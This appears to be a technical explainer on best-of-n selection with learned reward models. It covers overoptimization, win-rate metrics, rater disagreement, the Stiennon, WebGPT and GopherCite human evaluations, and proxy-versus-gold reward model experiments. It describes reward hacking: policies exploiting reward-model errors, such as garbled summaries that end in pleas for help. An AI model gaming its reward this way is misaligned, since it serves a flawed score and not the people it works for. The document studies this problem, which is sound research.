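# Best-of-n selection with learned rewards: how human agreement changes as selection grows stronger

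## Choosing the best of n samples with a learned reward

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a generative model without changing the model. The model produces n outputs for one request, a second model scores them, and the user receives the output with the highest score. Researchers also call this method reranking or rejection sampling. The scorer is usually a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to predict how much people will like an output.

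The method is old for the field and still common. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to select summaries of Reddit posts. According to Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, it often matches or beats more complex ways of steering a language model toward a reward, and the developers of Llama 2 used the outputs it selected for further training.

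Reward models are usually judged on pairs of typical outputs, where a decent model gives the higher score to the output people prefer about two times in three. Best-of-n selection is a harder task. The top-scoring output of 4 candidates is merely above average, but the top-scoring output of 2,048 is an extreme case, and it may rank first because it is very good or because the reward model badly overrates it. How far can people trust the top choice from 4, 64 or 2,048 candidates?

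### From pairs of outputs to a score

People find it easier to say which of two summaries or stories they like more than to grade one on an absolute scale, so developers collect comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Before seeing the post, the labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then marked their choice on a nine-point confidence scale. The released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

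To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores a and b, the model sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring output to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The scorer is a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. Each human comparison adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability, under the current scores, of the choice the person made. The loss is 0.13 if the output the person chose leads by two points, and 2.13 if the rejected output leads by two points. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss.

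Only differences between scores enter the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. This isn't a problem for best-of-n, because it compares only outputs for the same prompt.

Developers then check the reward model's held-out accuracy, the share of unseen human-labeled pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines accuracy relative to the distribution from which the pairs come. Accuracy on typical pairs therefore does not establish accuracy on pairs of very high-scoring outputs. Such outputs are rare in the test set, but best-of-n has to choose between them.

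### Drawing n and keeping one

The selection step needs no training. Stiennon and colleagues sampled N summaries of a post from one language model, with enough randomness that the summaries differed. They scored each summary with the reward model and kept the highest-scoring one. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over which summary the reader sees.

Researchers call that influence selection pressure. They measure it by n, or by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected outputs lies from the distribution of ordinary samples. Its unit here is the nat, a unit of information based on the natural logarithm. For best-of-n the standard formula is

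KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ranking all possible outputs by reward score gives each a percentile u from 0 to 1. Ordinary samples are spread evenly over u, with density 1. The highest-scoring of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence of the selected outputs from ordinary samples is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected outputs. Since log u averages −1/n over those outputs, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 6.63 for n = 2,048.

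The calculation uses only n, and not the text, the reward model or the raters, so the figure is n on a compressed scale. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives only an upper bound on the true divergence. Their simplest example of a gap is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never pass 0.69 nats but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula comes close when the same output rarely turns up twice, which is normal for long text but not for answers to a question like "What is the capital of France?". *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of generators, including the diffusion models that make images.

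Experimenters keep the formula as a convention because it lets them plot runs with n = 4 and n = 2,048 on one readable axis. It is less useful for comparing best-of-n with its main alternative, reinforcement learning, which retrains the generator to score higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement, and advises against comparing the two methods by KL. Best-of-n also quickly becomes impractical as KL divergence increases. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

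### A Gaussian model of the gain

A simple model gives a baseline for interpreting the experiments. In this model, the reward score and the value a person places on each sample are both normally distributed across many ordinary samples for one prompt. Both are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they have correlation ρ. When shown two outputs, the person prefers the one they value more.

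In this model an output with score s has an expected value of ρ·s. The selected output has the highest score of n draws, so

expected gain = ρ × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws).

The expected maximum has no simple exact formula, but statisticians have tabulated it. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. The approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.44 for n = 2,048.

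The correlation ρ also determines how often the score and a person rank two random samples in the same order, which happens with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. With ρ = 0.5 that is two thirds, close to the agreement rates of real reward models. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, a kind of text it was not trained on. The figures below therefore use ρ = 0.5.

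| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Expected top score (standard deviations) | Expected gain in human value at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | 3.44 | 1.72 |

Returns diminish fast. Going from 64 samples to 2,048 takes 32 times as many samples and adds 0.55 standard deviations of value, about as much as the first four samples add. The expected top score is nearly proportional to the square root of the KL figure (the ratio stays near 1.3 throughout the table), which is one reason researchers plot results against that square root.

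In this model, more selection never hurts, because each extra draw raises the expected maximum score and, when ρ is positive, also raises the expected value to the person by a smaller amount. The shortfall between score and value therefore grows. At n = 64, the expected score is 2.34 standard deviations above average, while the expected value is only 1.17 above. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The winning bidder may overpay, but in this model the person is still better off than with fewer draws, even though the shortfall is larger.

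### When more selection makes the output worse

Overoptimization is the range of selection pressure in which the reward model's score still rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. It is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A growing gap between score and quality counts as overoptimization only if quality itself falls.

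Gao and colleagues showed that this drop cannot occur if the score equals true quality plus independent normal noise and quality is itself normally distributed, because expected quality then keeps rising with the score. Their experiments, which used a larger reward model in place of people, did show a decline, so they concluded that there was some other kind of error. They mainly suspected that the reward model relied on a pattern that holds for ordinary outputs but fails for extreme ones. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

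Khalaf and colleagues constructed such a case. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and scored them with a reward model. They set the "true" reward equal to the score except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. As n grew, the true reward of the selected response first rose and then fell. Their theory implies that with an error of this shape the curve can turn only once, so there is a single best n. In other cases, the curve may rise throughout, or fall from the start if the highest-scoring outputs are bad enough.

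Ordinary accuracy tests miss such errors because random test pairs rarely include them. Suppose the reward model goes wrong only on the 1% of outputs that it scores highest. About 2% of random test pairs include one of these outputs, so the errors can lower held-out accuracy by at most about two percentage points. But best-of-4 returns one of them for 4% of prompts, best-of-16 for 15%, best-of-64 for 47%, and best-of-2,048 for nearly 100%. A reward model that is safe at small n can therefore be useless at large n, even though these errors barely affect its test accuracy.

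Errors can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. The highest scores then mostly belong to outputs with very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs. When quality itself is light-tailed, the strong form seems to require an additional condition. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed an example in which large errors tend to occur on poor outputs, and the expected quality of the selected output falls to its minimum. These results describe the limit as selection grows without bound, so experiments are needed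 to determine whether either form appears with a real reward model by n = 64.

### Four comparisons that all pass for agreement

The human agreement rate is the share of paired comparisons in which people prefer the output that the reward model scored higher. The rate depends heavily on which two outputs raters compare, and studies have paired outputs in at least four ways.

- Best against worst: the highest- and lowest-scoring of the n candidates.
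- Best against a random draw: the selected output and one ordinary sample. The share of comparisons that the selected output wins is its win rate.
- Best against a fixed reference: the selected output and some text that stays the same whatever n is, such as the human-written summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used.
- Pairs among the top candidates: for instance the highest-scoring output and the runner-up.

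The Gaussian model predicts all four from the same ρ. In the table ρ is again 0.5, and the fixed reference is one standard deviation better than the average sample.

| n | Best against worst | Best against a random draw | Best against the fixed reference | Top two candidates | Perfect selector against a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 65% | 30% | 61% | 80% |
| 16 | 92% | 74% | 45% | 58% | 94% |
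| 64 | 97% | 81% | 58% | 56% | 98.5% |
| 2,048 | 99.7% | 90% | 79% | 54% | 99.95% |

The same reward model and the same people can thus agree 97% or 56% of the time at n = 64, depending on which outputs are compared. Agreement is high for the best against the worst because the expected gap between their scores is twice the expected maximum (Cook, 2026, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*), or about 4.7 standard deviations. A scorer that could only recognize very bad outputs would pass this test. The top two candidates differ by only 0.38 standard deviations on average, so people would agree with the choice of a scorer with ρ = 0.5 only slightly more often than chance.

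As n grows, the agreement rate falls among top candidates and rises for best against worst, even though the reward model is unchanged. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved more generally that, with normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among outputs above a score threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises, while average quality keeps increasing. They call this situation benign. If the overall correlation is ρ = 0.5, the correlation within the top 1/64 of samples is about 0.19. A low agreement rate among top candidates is therefore no sign of overoptimization, and a high rate for best against worst does not rule it out, because an overrated, mediocre winner will usually still beat the worst of 64.

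Overoptimization shows up as a win rate that falls as n grows, measured against an opponent that does not change with n, either a random draw or a fixed reference. The random draw is easier to interpret because the win rate is known both for no selection, 50%, and for perfect selection, n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues derive the second value by drawing n + 1 samples, giving n of them to the selector and keeping one as the opponent. The best of all n + 1 is equally likely to be any of them, so it is among the selector's n samples with probability n/(n + 1). A perfect selector therefore wins with that probability, and none can do better. Win rates against a fixed reference lack these known values and depend on how good the reference is. If the reference in the table were an average sample instead of a good one, the win rate at n = 64 would be 90% instead of 58%, so it is risky to compare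 win rates from studies with different references.

### Subjective domains and the limit that disagreement sets

Here, a domain is subjective if it has no answer key and raters disagree with one another. Stiennon and colleagues describe summarization as a subjective task, and stories, edited prose and pictures are clearly more subjective. The raters' opinions are the only measure of success in these domains, and their disagreement limits how closely any reward model can agree with them.

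Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Even so, two labelers preferred the same summary in a pair only 72% of the time in the training data. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on a subset of comparisons. Where enough labelers had judged the same pair, taking the majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was noise that voting removes.

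A reward model can agree with a new rater more often than two raters agree with each other, because it can learn the majority view, which can predict a new rater better than another single rater does. Suppose two raters agree 72% of the time. If every pair of summaries splits opinion equally, the split must be about 83 to 17, and a scorer that always sides with the majority would agree with a new rater 83% of the time. If instead raters are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, no scorer can do better than 72%. The cap on a scorer's accuracy lies somewhere in that range, and the agreement rate alone does not determine where. On the news summaries, labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, which by the same calculation puts the cap between 67% and 79%. The reward model with 66.5% accuracy may therefore have had a good deal left to learn.

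Disagreement among raters also limits selection. In the Gaussian model, raters who agree 72% of the time have tastes that correlate at 0.64, and a perfect measure of their shared taste correlates with any one rater's taste at only ρ = 0.80. At that correlation, a rater prefers the best-of-64 sample to a random draw about 94% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a selector that ranked samples exactly as that rater does.

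Best-of-n also tends to produce the kind of pair people disagree about most, because all its candidates come from one model. The OpenAI researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time when they compared two varied samples from a single model already improved by reinforcement learning, against about 80% when one of the two summaries was the human-written reference. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first.

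## Summaries and researched answers judged by people as n grows

Researchers can test whether stronger selection produces better outputs by selecting at several values of n and asking people to judge each batch. This is expensive because each value of n requires new human judgments. Three early studies did this. OpenAI published one on Reddit summaries in 2020 and one on web-researched answers in 2021, and DeepMind published one on answers backed by quotations in 2022. Their models are long out of date, but few other studies have collected human judgments of this kind.

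### Reddit summaries chosen from up to 2,048 samples

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). After filtering, they had 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. They kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so that length would affect the judgments less. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. The labelers came from a freelancing site and two labeling firms, and they practiced on comparisons the researchers had already judged.

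For the best-of-n sweep, the team drew up to 2,048 samples per post from what the paper calls the supervised model, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the posters' own summaries. The team then selected among the samples using four scorers. Three were reward models: the final versions with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and an earlier 1.3-billion version trained on about 75% as much data. The fourth was ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written summary of the same post. ROUGE therefore had an advantage in the sweep, because it needs that human-written summary and would not have one in ordinary use.

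ROUGE still did worst. Labelers' preference for the summaries it selected peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any reward model, and quality fell much faster after the peak. This comparison implies that the reward models' curves also turned down, or at least flattened, before n = 2,048. But the researchers showed the peaks on a graph without giving n for any of them, and described the pattern cautiously ("appears", "suggests"). The sweep is therefore better evidence for how the scorers rank than for how many samples are safe.

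The paper's list of training data shows that about 18% of the final reward models' comparisons included a summary that an earlier reward model had picked from between 8 and 512 samples. If the earlier model overrated some kind of summary, many of its picks would be of that kind, and the labelers' judgments would train the next model to score them lower. The final models had therefore already been through several rounds of correction for the errors that best-of-n exposes. A developer who trains a reward model once, on ordinary pairs, and then selects from 2,048 samples has less reason to expect a late peak.

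Some errors remained after these rounds. In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. But the larger model scored a post's title above the same title printed twice in only 58% of cases. Both models also favored longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger model scored it higher only about 65% of the time.

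### The same kind of reward model under reinforcement learning

Stiennon and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to optimize against a reward model much more strongly than best-of-n can. They trained a series of summarizers against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, apparently the same one used in the best-of-n sweep. A penalty on KL divergence kept each summarizer close to the supervised model, and the team weakened this penalty from one summarizer to the next. Labelers then compared the results with the posters' own summaries.

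Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization grew stronger, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' actual preferences. At a KL divergence of 250 nats, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of unrelated posts, one about a broken fridge and another about a roommate's secret rent deal, repeated the same stock phrases and ended with pleas for help. The "What should I do?" test showed that the final reward model of the same size also scored closing pleas too highly, so reinforcement learning may have amplified that weakness.

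Best-of-n cannot reach this region, since 250 nats would take about 10^109 samples. KL is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, but the team also compared them at equal average reward, and labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality. The garbled summaries therefore show that this reward model had severe errors far from ordinary text, but not that selection from 64 or even 2,048 samples would find them.

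### Agreement falls as the summaries get better

A scorer can also become less reliable because the summaries it compares have improved. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often several scorers agreed with a labeler on pairs of summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same setting, so a scorer could not raise its agreement rate by telling a good model from a bad one.

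| Source of both summaries | ROUGE | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, Reddit posts | 57.7% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit posts | 56.9% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B reinforcement-learning model, Reddit posts | 49.9% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B supervised model, news articles | 55.2% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

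On the supervised models' Reddit summaries, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time. On the better summaries from the reinforcement-learning model, it agreed 50% of the time, which is chance level. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell from about 70% to 62%, but labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 70% to 60%. Better summaries differ in smaller ways, and people disagree more often about small differences. The larger reward model therefore still agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other, even though the summaries came from a model trained to score well on it. The 60% figure for labelers has a standard error of almost six points, so it is too uncertain to show that the reward model did better than a person.

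The right comparison for the reward model's 62% is the 60% agreement among labelers on pairs from the reinforcement-learning model. The reward model looks clearly worse than a person when compared with the 72% agreement among labelers across the training data, or the 73% in the paper's main evaluation. But those pairs often set a model's summary against a human-written one or another model's, which tends to make the choice easier.

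The smaller reward model did worse, agreeing with labelers 57.4% of the time on the improved summaries, barely more than the 55.8% for a rule that always picks the longer summary. Best-of-n also improves the output, so a scorer that is weak but useful on ordinary samples may, like ROUGE, be no use for choosing among the best ones.

### Web research with best-of-4, 16 and 64

OpenAI's next study, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), moved from summaries to paragraph-length answers. It fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write an answer with references. Most questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations. The models first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser as the models. The reward models then learned from about 16,000 comparisons of answers.

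Each comparison took about ten minutes. Most of the 56 contractors held at least an undergraduate degree, and the five most active supplied about half of the data. Contractors had to check whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, but they didn't have to do their own research. They agreed with one another 73% of the time, with half credit when one of two labelers was neutral.

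The team's three main systems were a 760-million-parameter model with best-of-4, a 13-billion-parameter model with best-of-16, and a 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64. Nakano and colleagues chose these pairings because they used computing power efficiently. Labelers preferred the largest system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A separate group of contractors, given only minimal instructions, preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Because model size and n rise together, differences among the three systems cannot be attributed to selection alone.

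In another experiment, labelers compared best-of-n answers from the 175-billion-parameter model with single answers from the same model. At n = 64, the selected answer won 68% of the time, counting ties as half a win, which is a modest gain. In the Gaussian model described earlier, answers selected by a scorer whose correlation with a rater's judgment is 0.5 would win 81% of such comparisons, while a 68% win rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, or agreement on about 59% of ordinary pairs. Ties may explain part of the shortfall. The rest could reflect noisy judgments, answers of very similar quality, or reward-model errors that grow with selection, but a single win rate is not enough to distinguish these causes.

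The same reward model helped less when used for reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the answers of a 175-billion model trained that way to the original model's answers 58% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations. Best-of-64 uses far more computing on each question. It can also visit many more websites and evaluate what it found afterwards, which helps when it is hard to predict which search will find a good source. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitation-trained model and on best-of-n selections, so it may have scored those more reliably than the output of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from. The experiment did not separate these causes, and the extra computing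 alone might account for much of the gap.

### A whole curve from one pool of samples

Human judgments were too slow and noisy for testing every n, so Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the comparison data, to predict how human preference would change with n. The original reward model chose the answers, and this validation model scored them. If both models had been trained on the same data, an error that lifted an answer to the top could also have raised its validation score.

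To estimate the result of best-of-n, the team drew one pool of N answers for each question and calculated the average result over every possible group of n answers from that pool. This takes less computation than drawing n new answers, keeping the best, scoring it and repeating many times for each value of n.

Suppose the pool holds four answers with validation scores of 2, 5, 7 and 4, listed from the lowest to the highest score on the original reward model. The original model's top-ranked answer has only the third-highest validation score. For n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top-ranked answer is selected from three of them, the second from two, the third from one, and the lowest from none. The expected validation score is (3 × 4 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 5)/6 = 5.17.

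| n | Possible groups | Groups won, from lowest-ranked to highest-ranked answer | Expected validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 |

Four answers thus give the whole curve for this question, and in this example the curve shows overoptimization after n = 2. In general, an answer ranked i-th from the bottom wins a group only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. It therefore wins a share of the groups equal to

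C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each answer's validation score by its share and adding up gives the estimate, which is correct on average. The researchers then average over many questions. OpenAI likewise calls repeated best-of-n runs the naive approach and recommends a more efficient estimator.

The curve is least certain when n is large. At n = N, the estimate for each question depends on a single answer, while at small n it draws on most of the pool. Neighboring points also share most of their answers, so a smooth curve doesn't mean that the points independently confirm each other. The same calculation would work with human ratings in place of validation scores, but people would have to rate nearly the whole pool. At ten minutes per judgment, rating 64 answers to one question would take more than ten hours.

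Nakano and colleagues found that the prediction matched human preference well up to n = 64. They expected it to be too optimistic at much larger n, because selection would eventually exploit errors that the two reward models share. Even at small n, a persuasive wrong answer could raise both the predicted and the measured curve, because both reward models and the human test relied on labelers following the same instructions. The team found that labelers struggled to spot subtle fabrications, and warned that the procedure rewards references chosen to convince.

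### Answers with a quotation attached

DeepMind's study asked people to rate answers one at a time as well as in pairs. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter system that answers questions and supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 33,000 rated pairs, chose among the candidates. Raters then marked whether the selected answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. Three raters judged each answer, and the majority decided.

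This measure doesn't require comparing one answer with another. The study used Natural Questions, where most questions call for a short fact, and ELI5, where they call for an explanation. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, for a single answer and for one selected from n. The 90% confidence margins are six to eight percentage points.

| Questions | How the model was trained | Single answer | Selected answer |
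|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (115) | Supervised | 50.4% | 80.0% (n = 64) |
| Natural Questions (115) | Reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (n = 64) |
| ELI5 (121) | Supervised | 36.4% | 57.9% (n = 64) |
| ELI5 (121) | Reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% (n = 16) |

Selection helped a great deal in every row, with diminishing returns as n grew. Some of the gain came from having more sources to choose from, rather than from better writing, because each candidate drew on one search result and the system rotated through the results. With selection, the supervised model overtook the reinforcement-learning model on Natural Questions, as in WebGPT, but the reinforcement-learning model stayed ahead on ELI5 at every n.

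The last row stops at 16 because that n gave the best ratings. Menick and colleagues also tried 64, so people's ratings of this model stopped improving somewhere between 16 and 64. This could be an early sign of overoptimization, or it could be chance. With 121 questions, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about six points if the ratings vary independently, so a true decline of five points could easily go unnoticed. Picking the best n from the same ratings also biases the 66.9% slightly upward.

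The separate ratings give more reason for suspicion, because raters found this model's ELI5 answers plausible less often as n grew. The combined rate still rose by about 20 points from a single answer to best-of-16, so support from the quotations must have improved enough to outweigh this loss. Raters found one ELI5 answer in the paper supported but not plausible. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the system replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that says so. Heavier selection may have favored replies that were easy to back with a quotation over replies that explained something, a shift that is hard to see in a single overall rating.

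GopherCite's best-of-64 answers to ELI5 questions won 42.9% of comparisons with top Reddit answers, while WebGPT's won 69%. This is weak evidence about which system was better, because GopherCite faced stronger Reddit answers. DeepMind had kept only those that contained a link and were of moderate length. The two studies also used different questions, raters and instructions.

### Whether anyone has repeated the sweep

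All three studies relied mainly on people who had learned to apply the researchers' standards. DeepMind collected its training data only from contractors who matched the researchers' preferences on at least 85% of a test set. Such raters make the curves less noisy, but the curves then reflect the researchers' idea of a good answer more than an ordinary reader's. Only WebGPT's comparison with Reddit answers used newly hired raters with minimal instructions, and it did not vary n for a fixed model.

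The gains reported from 2020 to 2022 may overstate what the same n would bring now. A 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer from 2020 made many plain mistakes, and a reward model could improve results a lot by avoiding them. Candidates from a current model are usually all competent, and the agreement figures for Reddit summaries suggest that choosing among good candidates is harder for both reward models and people. But reward models have also improved, and these studies don't show which change matters more.

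No later study appears to have had people judge summaries or researched answers all the way up to 2,048 samples. One reason is the cost of human preference data, which Gao and colleagues cited in 2022 when they used a larger reward model in place of people. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared how simulated and human annotators ranked training methods. The rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98, but two pairs of methods came out in opposite orders. In one pair, people gave a model trained by reinforcement learning a win rate of 55.1% and ChatGPT 52.9%, while the simulated annotators gave them 46.8% and 61.4%. The location of a best-of-n curve's peak also depends on differences of a few points, so simulated annotators could put it in the wrong place even if they ranked methods well overall.

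Other recent tests fix n or measure something other than preference. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers and scored the choices on seven benchmarks, most of which test mathematics, knowledge, coding or following instructions. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) varied n for generated images and measured accuracy. On hard prompts, accuracy rose until about n = 120 and then stayed flat. Accuracy fell only on prompts with new objects, by 0.6 points between its peak at n = 20 and n = 32.

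The closest recent approach to a human curve reuses old ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. Instead of generating new outputs, they gave more weight to the items with high scores and calculated how the average human rating changed. For mild selection, they showed that

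gain in human rating ≈ A√d + Bd,

where d is the KL divergence from the original collection. A measures how closely the score tracks human ratings, and a negative B means that the gain is starting to level off. With both numbers estimated from 30% of the items, the formula predicted the gain on the rest better than A alone did. Choi and colleagues checked it only up to 0.10 nats, however, and the standard formula already gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2.

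## Experiments in which a larger model stands in for people

Neighboring points on a best-of-n curve differ so little that measuring the curve with people takes a very large number of judgments. Suppose a study wants to detect a fall of two percentage points in the win rate between n = 64 and n = 2,048. With m judgments at each n, the standard error of the difference between two win rates near 50% is about 71/√m points, so a two-point fall equals two standard errors when m = 5,000. Measuring one curve for one reward model at ten values of n then takes 50,000 judgments, about three quarters as many as in the dataset of Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. Those judgments would cost $12,500 at the 25 cents a pair paid to crowdworkers for *AlpacaFarm*, and would take more than 8,000 hours at the ten minutes a pair that WebGPT's contractors needed.

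Gao and colleagues wanted dozens of curves, for reward models of many sizes trained on different amounts of data, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all work on overoptimization before it also relied on synthetic judges, partly because people cannot supply scores in time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still uses this design, testing its reward models by selecting from up to 405 samples and scoring the winners with a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

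### One reward model trained to copy another

The gold reward model of Gao and colleagues had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model that followed written instructions. The experiment treated its scores as correct by definition. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

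A proxy then chose the answer, as in ordinary best-of-n. Because the gold model could easily score every candidate, the researchers could use the pooled estimator from WebGPT. They normalized the gold scores so that answers sampled without selection had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

As n grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell, while the proxies' own scores kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold curve fits

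R(d) = d(α − βd).

The number α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. In the Gaussian model described earlier, the expected top score is about 1.3d and the gain is ρ times that, so α is about 1.3ρ and β is zero. Any positive β means the curve departs from that model, and Gao and colleagues attribute this departure mainly to the proxies' errors on extreme answers.

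The peak follows from setting the slope to zero. Since R(d) = αd − βd², the slope is α − 2βd, which vanishes at

d = α/2β.

The gain reaches its maximum, α²/4β, at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147. The gain at the peak is one standard deviation of gold score.

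| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 0.92 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. Going from 147 samples to 2,048 lowers the gain by 0.08 standard deviations, or about two percentage points of win rate against a random draw. Detecting a fall this small took 5,000 judgments per point. In this example, best-of-n is never worse than no selection at any practical n, since the gain reaches zero only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

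The n at which the peak occurs is much less certain than the peak's height. The peak would occur at an n of about 1,400 if β were 0.2, and about 43 if β were 0.3. The KL divergence at the peak depends on the square of α/β, and n grows exponentially with KL divergence, so a small error in either coefficient changes the best n several-fold. A developer can therefore be fairly sure of the gain from best-of-64 but have little idea whether the best n is 40 or 1,000.

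Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores well in an experiment up to n = 60,000. They had no derivation for it, though, and could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxies' own scores. The formula also predicts only averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score of the selected answer can jump up and down as n grows.

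### Larger proxies and more comparisons

With the amount of training data fixed, both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, roughly with the logarithm of its size. β fell, so the curves of larger proxies bent down less. The trends were regular enough for the researchers to predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size.

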